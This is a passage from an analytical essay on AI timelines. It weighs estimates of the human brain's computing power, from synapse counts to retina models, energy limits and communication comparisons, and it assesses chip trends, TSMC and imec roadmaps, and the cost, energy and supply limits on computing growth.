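These figures depend heavily on how many cells can share one network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation is in the early layers, and adding cells requires little more. Carlsmith divides the total among 2,500 cells. If he had used the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the computation per cell would have been about 200 times higher.

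The networks leave out some of what the retina does, since the researchers tested them only on small black-and-white images of a narrow range of scenes. The networks may also use much more computing than the job requires. An efficient image classifier, a program that names the main object in a picture, takes in larger colour images, runs at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and must do some of the retina's work. Predicting every spike is also more demanding than extracting edges. Carlsmith treats the results as weak evidence for requirements above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which seems right because nobody has yet looked for the smallest network that could do the job.

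### Scaling up from hearing, language and sight

The same method works with any part of the brain whose task a machine can perform:

brain's FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain that does the task

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from Lloyd Watts's software for locating the source of a sound, which used about 10¹¹ calculations a second. He assumed that the brain regions that do this task make up 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole. His 1999 estimate, based on counting synapses, was 200 times as high. Eric Drexler made two similar estimates in 2019. He assumed that a speech recogniser running on 10⁹ FLOP/s did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives about 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole, and that a translation system running on 10¹¹ FLOP/s did the work of 1%, which gives 10¹³. Carlsmith reports all three of these task-based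 estimates but did not check them.

He examined sight more closely. The objection that the retina is a special case has less force here, because the visual cortex is part of the cortex. He started with EfficientNet-B2, a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses include the right label 95% of the time, which is roughly as good as a person. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

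Carlsmith then needed the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition, and a correction for everything people still do better than the classifier. He tried three combinations (V1 is the area where visual signals first reach the cortex):

| Share of capacity used for recognition | Share of the whole brain | Correction | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
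| 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The factor of 10 accounts for the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the classifier takes in about 150,000 values. The factor of 100 accounts for the extra computation needed by a larger network that works better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

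Networks trained only to classify images predict activity in the visual cortex well, which is some reason to think the comparison is meaningful. In one study of monkeys, such a network accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in V1. But in the same study, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. In mice, V1 also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. If recognition is only one of many things the visual cortex does, recognition's share of the work may have no definite value, a problem Carlsmith illustrates by asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

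The choice of task also makes a large difference. A leading program in 2020 for locating several objects in a picture used 300 times as much computing per image as the classifier. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. An estimate based on mental arithmetic would therefore be far too low, making a pocket calculator equal to many brains. Forecasters avoid this by choosing tasks that evolution shaped the brain to do, such as seeing and hearing. But they can only use tasks that machines have mastered, and these may be the ones that need the least computing, which would bias the estimates low.

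To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from the visual cortex, Carlsmith would have to assume that an image classifier uses only about 0.1% of the computing needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that the range from counting synapses isn't far too low.

### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The energy method makes no attempt to describe what the brain does. It starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. To erase a bit is to put a memory cell into a known state whatever it held before. This makes the cell more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else. The minimum depends only on the temperature T, in kelvins, and Boltzmann's constant k:

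energy per bit = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The figure of 310 kelvins is body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² because it uses less than half the correct energy per bit. Perhaps 40% of the 20 watts goes to keeping cells alive, but allowing for this hardly changes the result.

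The contested part is getting from erasures to FLOP/s. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so with 8-bit numbers it loses at least 8 bits. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results. Different assumptions about a brain's "operations" therefore give different ceilings, which Carlsmith calculates:

| Assumption | Maximum FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP needed corresponds to at least one erased bit | 7 × 10²¹ |
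| Each is an 8-bit operation that erases 8 bits | 10²¹ |
| Each uses at least one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel | 10²⁰ |
| Each erases about 500 bits, as 8-bit multiplication does in current digital circuits | 10¹⁹ |

However, physics does not require the brain to work like an ordinary computer. A machine that keeps one of the two numbers it multiplies can recover the other from the answer, so it has lost no information and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for that step. In theory, any computation can be made reversible with only modest extra time and memory. *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, a set of notes published by Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, records Christiano's view that the energy needed to erase bits therefore cannot by itself cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

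Christiano accepted a ceiling anyway, because reversible computing needs extremely refined hardware and the brain shows no sign of having it. An ordinary computer can spend energy to force its parts into the state that the next step needs, but a reversible computer's calculation has to work whatever state its parts are in. The brain is warm and noisy, has large components, and relies on chemicals drifting from place to place. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith's limit of about 10²⁰ molecules a second would then allow no more than about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

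Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, was less sure. He thought some nearly reversible processes might exist in the brain and play a role in computation, though he saw no evidence in biology of the kind of reversible computing that engineers in his field attempt. On balance, the case for a ceiling is strong, but it rests mainly on what biologists know about the brain's hardware and surprisingly little on Landauer's principle. The ceiling is strong evidence against an estimate as high as 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the computing power needed to run a detailed model of every neuron. It cannot show whether the right figure is closer to 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which matters far more to the forecast.

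Energy use can also provide a direct estimate instead of a limit. In 1989 Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a nerve signal uses to jump between two gaps in a fibre's insulation and got 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. The physicist Karlheinz Meier calculated the power used by 100 billion neurons that each fire once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, and by 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive a signal once a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal. Each part comes to 10 watts, so the total matches the brain's 20. Sandberg notes that counting the ATP molecules involved gives about the same energy per signal. This is good evidence that the number of signals is about right, but it doesn't show how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of each one.

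### Comparing how information moves

Computers also need fast connections, so AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, proposed comparing brains with computers on communication. It used a benchmark called TEPS (traversed edges per second), which measures how many edges, or lines between points, a computer can follow per second while searching a huge random network.

AI Impacts treated the brain's neurons as the points, its synapses as the lines and each spike crossing a synapse as one line followed. This gave about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The group then found that eight leading supercomputers had fairly consistent ratios of about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, in Carlsmith's rounding.

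The TEPS estimate mostly reuses an existing measurement. The brain's TEPS is the number of spikes crossing synapses each second, which is also the starting point for the synapse-count estimate. The TEPS estimate then multiplies this by 500 to 600 operations per spike, whereas Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. The higher multiplier comes from the design of eight supercomputers, and there is little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication.

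Christiano suggested comparing the brain's communication with that of a single chip. If a neuron fires about once a second and its spike is timed to the millisecond, the spike could come at any of 1,000 moments, so it carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Microsecond precision would only double this. Using estimates of the total length of the brain's fibres, he put its communication at about 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. The V100, a graphics chip used for AI, moves 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second to and from other chips and 10¹² to and from its own memory. Both figures are higher than the brain's. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, if we knew nothing else, we might therefore guess that the brain's computing power is also no greater than the chip's, about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

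Carlsmith points out that a V100 holds only 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, while the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. At one byte per synapse, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 chips, with a combined speed of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Comparing memory instead of communication raises the estimate by a factor of thousands.

Moravec also used memory, which seemed to confirm his figure. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses make 100 million megabytes, which matches his 100 million MIPS. That ratio no longer held by the time of the V100, which does about 3,000 operations a second for every byte of memory, compared with one under Moravec's rule. The agreement he noticed depended on the kind of computer people bought in the 1990s. Ratios of computing to communication have shifted in the same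 way, and Christiano noted that applying those of older processors to the brain would give very low estimates.

### Combining the methods

The estimates from all the methods, including the synapse count, cover ten orders of magnitude:

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|
| Counting synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, using robot vision programs | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, using neural-network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
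| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy ceiling | No more than 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication compared with a V100 | No more than 10¹⁴ |

It is better to spread probability across the estimates according to how much we trust each method than to average them, so that the high estimates keep some weight. If one method gave 10¹² and another gave 10²⁰, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 10¹⁶, but the disagreement would be evidence that at least one method is badly wrong, not that the truth lies in between. The energy argument then limits how much probability can go above about 10²¹.

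Carlsmith's two overall judgements, better than even odds that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and under 10% for more than 10²¹, leave a forecaster to fill in the rest, perhaps like this:

| FLOP/s required | Probability | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10¹⁵ | 55% | Lower half of the synapse count; robot vision; the V100 comparison |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 25% | Upper half of the synapse count; visual cortex; TEPS |
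| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 15% | Neural-network models of neurons and retinas |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% | The chance that the energy argument fails |

These percentages are only an example, and someone who puts more weight on the network models could reasonably double the third. Each row then leads to its own date and probability.

Several methods give results near 10¹⁵, but their agreement is weak evidence for a narrower range because the methods are far from independent. If six independent methods were each typically wrong by a factor of 100, their combined estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 6 or 7. But TEPS, Meier's energy budget and Christiano's estimate of communication all assume, as the synapse count does, that neurons fire about once a second. If the true average were 10 Hz, all of these estimates would be too low. They also all count spikes, so they would leave out any important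 computing inside dendrites or in the chemistry of the cell.

Estimates from the retina and visual cortex depend less on spikes, but they leave more room for choice. A forecaster can get almost any answer between 10¹² and 10²⁰ by choosing the task, the share of the brain and the correction. Forecasters usually know what earlier authors found, and they are less likely to recheck their inputs when a result is near the accepted figure. The ranges are also so wide that most would overlap even if some were wrong. The energy ceiling is the most independent check, but it only rules out very high figures.

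Testing the approach on a chip that people understand gives another reason for caution. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which switch up to 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith notes is 200,000 times its real speed. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way if synapses are more like transistors than arithmetic units.

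### Whether the number is informative

Some critics think that no refinement of these methods would help much. Sandberg, who has worked on such estimates for years, argues that assuming some number of operations for the brain and then deriving its energy use "will give you any answer you want". The wide range of published estimates supports him. AI Impacts collected several and found a median of 10¹⁸, a thousand times Carlsmith's figure, and Sandberg once used 10²² to 10²⁵ to be safe. Others argue that conscious thought is what matters, which would make nearly everything these methods count irrelevant. They argue that conscious thought may handle 40 bits a second or less, and that a person may learn only about a billion bits in a lifetime.

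Sandberg's deeper objection is that the amount of computation a task requires depends on the level at which a system performs it. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because people have to use slow, general-purpose thought. An AI might likewise work directly with ideas that the brain represents through billions of spikes. Sandberg thinks nobody can say whether that would be enough until we understand intelligence, and by then the question will no longer matter.

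This is a serious objection to treating 10¹⁵ as a threshold at which machines become intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some such number would be enough, which is all the forecast's first premise requires. Rough estimates can also expose bad arguments, as in Sandberg's own paper. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss dismissed worries about AI partly because, he said, a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power. Sandberg calculated that at the average efficiency of computers then in use, this implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, far above most estimates for the brain. He added that graphics chips could already recognise speech fairly well, and that speech recognition, though a small part of what a brain does, is more than a hundred-billionth of it.

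## Choosing a hardware trend and judging how long it can continue

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster needs a rate of growth. The usual choice is "Moore's law", but people use that name for at least five quantities. These grew more or less together until the mid-2000s and have come apart since:

| Quantity | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) | On course to double in about ten years |
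| Clock speed (cycles per second) | Very little since the mid-2000s |
| Energy efficiency (operations per joule) | Doubles every three to four years |
| Price-performance (operations per second per dollar) | Doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Size of the largest cluster (operations per second of many linked chips) | Can double in under a year when spending rises fast |

The choice of hardware trend can move a forecast by decades. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings, or about 11 years if each doubling takes 1.7 years and about 66 years if each takes ten.

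### What Moore predicted and why clock speeds stalled

In a 1965 article in the magazine *Electronics*, Moore considered how many components a chip should carry to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but beyond some point defects ruin too many chips. The number that made components cheapest had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 65,000 by 1975, a thousandfold increase in ten years.

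In 1975 Gordon Moore attributed the growth in the number of components per chip to larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. The layouts had little waste left to remove, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The popular figure of 18 months is usually credited to David House, an Intel executive who was predicting chip performance and so counted faster transistors as well as additional ones.

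The count of transistors held up well. Samavedam, in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, shows the number per chip still following Moore's law between 1970 and 2020. What failed was a companion rule that Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published with colleagues in 1974. Dennard scaling says that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, a square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before, even though it holds more transistors and they switch faster. It follows from the formula for the power a switching transistor uses:

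power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor has to move for each volt. Suppose every length shrinks by 30%, which halves the area. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its old value:

| | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock rising | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage² | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
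| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower its switch-on voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts. With the voltage fixed, raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre in each generation. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004. The fastest desktop processors now briefly reach about 6 GHz, but would be about two thousand times faster than the Pentium 4 if clock speeds had doubled every two years.

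In 2017, An Steegen, then an executive at the Belgian chip research institute imec, described an earlier period of "happy scaling", when each generation doubled the number of transistors per area for the same cost. She said the industry had been off that path for 10 to 12 years. The number of transistors still doubled, but shrinking them brought diminishing returns. She also referred to "dark silicon", the parts of a chip that must stay off so that the rest does not overheat.

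Designers used the additional transistors to do more things at once instead of doing one thing faster. This suits neural networks, because most of their work is multiplications that do not depend on one another. It helps much less when each step needs the result of the previous one. Moore's law alone therefore no longer supports Bostrom's expectation that faster processors would make an AI think faster.

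### How fast price-performance has improved

The research organisation Epoch AI measured price-performance in 2022 from 470 models of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers later tried another method, with data on which chips companies actually bought:

| Data | Doubling time in years | Uncertainty in years |
|---|---|---|
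| All 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| 26 GPUs common in machine learning | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| 57 GPUs that led on price-performance when released | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| AI chips sold, early 2023 to late 2025 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.3 |

The first three rows measure 32-bit operations and give 95% intervals, while the last gives a 90% interval. Epoch AI preferred about 2.5 years for the earlier period, because the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs might only mean that researchers had started buying better chips. Based on the data, it considered anything under two years or over three implausible.

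Earlier studies had disagreed more. Epoch AI lists doubling times of 1.6 years from Nordhaus in 2001 and from Muehlhauser and Rieber in 2014, both measured in MIPS per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom found 1.7 years in MIPS but 2.3 in FLOP/s. A forecaster who applies a rate from the older literature to an estimate in FLOP/s will therefore tend to predict too early a date. "Huang's law" comes from a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. That would be a doubling every 1.1 years, which does not fit the long-run data.

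For the newer figure, Epoch AI added up the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars, so widely sold chips count for more than rare ones. Computing power per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with an interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations per second, where bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. By late 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 1.8 × 10¹¹ on 8-bit numbers.

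It is unclear whether a doubling time of 1.7 years is better than 2.46 for a forecast made now. The 1.7-year figure covers the right chips and the prices people actually paid, but it is based on only twelve quarters, and progress over them was very uneven. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from the first six quarters alone would give a doubling time of 12 years, while using only the last six would give one year. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years.

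The new figures may differ from the old ones because the trend accelerated or because Epoch changed what it measured. The intervals for machine-learning GPUs and for chips sold overlap almost completely. A forecaster should run the forecast with both rates and see how much the result changes.

### Where the gains came from

A trend that combines several sources of improvement will slow when one of them runs out, so it helps to break it down by source. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, which companies began buying in 2025, with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 performs about 200 times as many bit-operations per second and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it provides 37 times as much computing power per dollar. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled 5.2 times in nine years, or once every 1.7 years.

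Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100 and 208 billion for the GB300's processor, about 14 times as many. Roughly a factor of five comes from denser transistors, and the rest comes from more silicon, since the newer processor joins two very large chips. The remaining factor of about 15 in the overall improvement comes from using the transistors better, with somewhat higher clock speeds and a much larger share of the chip devoted to circuits that only multiply and add grids of numbers. Measured in doublings, smaller transistors account for only about a third of the improvement.

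Specialised circuits give a large gain that is hard to repeat. A general-purpose chip uses most of its transistors and energy to fetch instructions and move data, and designers can remove that overhead only once. They can specialise further, for instance by building chips for one kind of neural network, but once most of a chip is already doing arithmetic, there is less overhead left to remove.

Lower precision adds to the gains. The P100 is fastest with 16-bit numbers and the GB300 with 4-bit numbers. The improvement would be about four times larger if we counted operations per second without adjusting for the number of bits. Counting bit-operations removes most of this effect but not all of it, because halving the number of bits more than halves the size of a multiplying circuit.

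Precision also can't fall below one bit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to model a synapse. If he is right, a forecaster comparing chips with brains should use a chip's 8-bit speed rather than its faster 4-bit speed, unless there is reason to think 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough for the brain's work.

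Bergal's 2019 estimates, reported by Epoch AI, show how much precision and specialisation can change a trend. The doubling time was 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that fuses a multiplication with an addition. Epoch did not trust the last figure because it came from only nine data points, and it found no significant difference between 32-bit and 16-bit in its own larger dataset. Still, a forecaster could have defended almost any rate in that range by choosing which operation to count.

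Plain spending has been far more important than any of these for total computing power:

computing power bought = dollars spent × operations per second per dollar

Based on Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold over the same period. The computing power sold in a quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, doubling every six months, and three-quarters of those doublings came from spending. The rapid growth of clusters mostly reflects investors' willingness to spend rather than an acceleration of Moore's law.

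Profit margins also affect the price. Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's high margin. Competition could reduce that margin and make price-performance improve faster for a few years without any progress in engineering. But that gain could happen only once, and a factor of 2.5 is only 1.3 doublings.

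### What TSMC plans up to 2029

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) explains that names such as "2 nanometre" stopped matching any length on the chip years ago. Forecasters therefore have to use measured transistor density instead. The best guide for the rest of the decade is the published plan of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

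TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in late 2025. Its successor, A14, is due in 2028, and TSMC (2025) promises over 20% more logic density than N2, logic being the part of a chip that computes rather than stores data. 大原 (2026) gives an updated figure of 23% in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露! Forksheetスキップの背景と、世界最小6T SRAM実証で見えた2030年への布石*. A13 is due in 2029 and needs 6% less area than A14, according to TSMC (2026). A12, another version of A14 due in 2029, supplies power from the back of the chip to leave more room for wiring on the front.

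If a design needs 6% less area, density rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.94, or 1.06. The plan then compares with a two-year doubling as follows:

| Process | Start of production | Density planned (N2 = 1) | Density with a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.20 to 1.23 | 2.8 |
| A13 | 2029 | 1.28 to 1.31 | 4 |

This is growth of 6 to 7% a year, which doubles density in ten to eleven years. Between 1998 and 2010, logic density grew 50% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, according to imec charts reported by Wccftech. The leading manufacturer's own plans already fall short of a Moore's law that doubles density every two years.

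Energy efficiency improves a little faster. A14 can cut power by up to 30% at the same speed. If TSMC achieves the full 30%, chips will do 1.43 times as much work per joule after three years, and at that rate efficiency will double in about six years. Designers can instead run A14 up to 15% faster at the same power. Combined with the gain in density, this gives about 1.4 times as much computing from the same area in three years, but also more heat. Growth of 49% a year would give 3.3 times as much computing over the same period.

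These rates may not apply directly to AI chips before 2030. Nvidia makes its Blackwell processors on a process family that TSMC introduced in 2020, so the chips companies were buying in 2025 did not yet use the two generations that followed. AI chips can still become denser by moving to N2, even though N2's successors barely improve on it. TSMC's plan also looks fairly secure, since Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. So the slow growth in density should affect AI chips mostly towards the end of the decade and afterwards.

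### Stacked transistors and the years after 2030

For later years the main guide is imec's roadmap, which major chipmakers helped to draw up. It gives two dimensions for a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble logic. The cell's width depends on the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. That distance is 48 nanometres at N2, and Always Be Curious gives 39 nanometres for A3, a node that imec expects in 2038. The height of the cell falls from about 132 nanometres to about 50 over the same period. Multiplying the two gives the change in density:

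(48 × 132) ÷ (39 × 50) = 6,336 ÷ 1,950 ≈ 3.2

Growth by a factor of 3.2 between 2026 and 2038 is about 10% a year, or a doubling every seven years. Doubling every two years would produce a factor of 64 over the same period.

Almost all of this gain comes from making cells shorter. According to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*, the distance between gates stays at 42 nanometres from the A10 node, around 2030, until at least the A5 node in the mid-2030s. To keep shrinking cells, imec relies on the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic needs both n-type and p-type transistors, which today sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. Intel's experiments suggest that this could make logic circuits 30 to 50% smaller. That reduction is already included in the factor of 3.2, since the shorter cells in imec's plan assume stacking.

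Stacking also cannot be repeated as cheaply as shrinking could. When engineers made transistors smaller, the same number of manufacturing steps produced more of them. A second layer needs its own steps, and a fault in either layer can ruin the chip. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* acknowledges a concern in the industry about whether the design will extend to later nodes. A manufacturer would be reluctant to pay for such a large change if it served only one generation.

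The dates themselves keep moving:

| Milestone | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| imec's A7 node | About 2030 | 2033 |
| imec's A3 node | 2035 | 2038 |
| First commercial CFETs | 2033 | 2036 |
| TSMC's wafer-sized system, SoW-X | 2027 | 2029 |

The earlier date for A7 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. The date for CFETs, which are stacked transistors, moved fastest. In the middle of 2026 imec expected them at A7, but 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports that in November its chief executive said real commercial use would have to wait until 2036. The 2036 date comes from a single report on a technology news site, and the two dates may not refer to quite the same thing. IBM is more optimistic and hopes to mass-produce its own stacked design within five years at best. No company has announced a production schedule.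 TSMC has so far shown a test circuit of about a thousand stacked transistors, while an AI chip has hundreds of billions of transistors.

A three-year delay to A3 would lengthen the doubling time of density from seven years to almost nine. Such roadmaps help chipmakers and their suppliers coordinate, so they tend to describe what will happen if every part of the plan works. A forecaster would be unwise to treat them as median predictions.

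Packaging is another way to put more transistors together. A single chip can be no larger than a reticle, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can expose at once. TSMC now joins chips into packages of 5.5 times that area and plans packages of 14 times that area in 2028, enough for about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. The wafer-sized system would reach 40 times the reticle area. Larger packages shorten the distances that data has to travel, which saves energy and reduces the time chips spend waiting. But ten chips in one package still cost about as much to make as ten separate chips, so packaging raises the computing power of one device much more than the computing power per dollar.

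The same goes for what imec calls CMOS 2.0, in which designers split a processor into layers and make each layer on whichever process suits it. This at least saves money, because only the densest logic has to use the most expensive process.

### Limits from cost, energy and supply

Moore's original claim was economic, and it may fail before the physical claim about transistor density does. A new process makes transistors cheaper only if density rises by more than the cost of a wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers print chips. If an A14 wafer costs 20 to 23% more than an N2 wafer, its transistors will be no cheaper than N2's. When density doubled with each generation, a wafer could cost 50% more and each transistor would still cost 25% less.

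Even a modest shrink can make chips cheaper. 大原 gives the example of a 20 by 30 millimetre chip on A13. Trimming 3% from each side raises the number of chips that fit on a wafer from 93 to 98 and, with a typical defect rate, the number that work from 53 to 57. At the same price per wafer, each working chip costs 7% less. This saving is useful to a company that sells millions of chips, but it provides only about a tenth of a doubling to a forecast that requires price-performance to double.

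Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage, using Landauer's principle for the minimum energy of switching. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

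A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. Epoch AI cites a study of more than 4,000 GPUs by Sun and colleagues (2019), who found that FLOP/s per watt doubles every three to four years. At that rate, the industry would reach the ceiling between about 2046 and 2054. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would do so before 2040. The estimate of the ceiling is uncertain and applies only to CMOS, so it does not rule out further progress with another technology. The limit hardly matters before 2030, but a forecast that extends a fast efficiency trend much past the 2030s should name the technology that would replace CMOS.

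Electricity supply matters sooner. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 5.4 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its standard. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5.4 million of them would need up to 3.8 gigawatts. Newer chips do about twice as much computation per joule, so the chips sold that quarter would need about 2 gigawatts before cooling, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Even if sales stopped growing, five years of sales at that rate would add 40 gigawatts, roughly 8% of average electricity use in the United States.

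If operations per dollar double every 1.7 years but operations per joule double only every three to four, the power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips also doubles every three to four years. A company with a constant budget for chips would need more and more electricity to run them, and its power bill would become a growing share of the total cost. Price-performance figures based on the purchase price exclude this electricity cost. Epoch's figures also exclude the rest of the server, the network and the building.

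Memory could also limit supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. TSMC planned packages with 12 or more stacks for 2027 and plans one with 20 for 2028, so demand for memory will rise even if the number of packages does not. Epoch's prices cover the whole accelerator module, so a memory shortage could slow gains in price-performance even if processors kept improving on schedule.

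Spending on AI chips cannot keep growing at its recent pace. It grew about 2.7-fold a year between early 2023 and late 2025. Five more years of growth at that rate, starting from $60 billion a quarter, would take annual spending to about $37 trillion, a third of the world's current output. Well before then, the growth of clusters has to slow towards the rate at which price-performance improves, plus whatever increase in budgets the economy can support.

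### The case that progress will continue

*Looking to the Future* quotes a complaint in the chip industry's own roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) 2.0, that publications have announced the death of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s. According to the roadmap, a new method of scaling took over each time the old one ended.

The history of transistors gives this argument some support. When flat transistors leaked too much, manufacturers turned the channel that carries the current into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. When fins reached their limits, they switched to stacks of thin sheets with the gate wrapped all the way round, which is what N2 uses. Stacked transistors would be the next step, followed by channels made from materials a few atoms thick. Researchers have already made devices with these thin materials on standard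 production equipment, and *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of them worked. However, imec's roadmap places these materials in the distant future.

Some confident predictions that transistors would stop shrinking have been wrong. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported a prediction in the 2015 ITRS that manufacturers would find further shrinking uneconomic by 2021. They were still shrinking transistors, slowly, in 2026. The ITRS also predicted that they would turn to vertical layers instead, which they have barely begun to do for logic.

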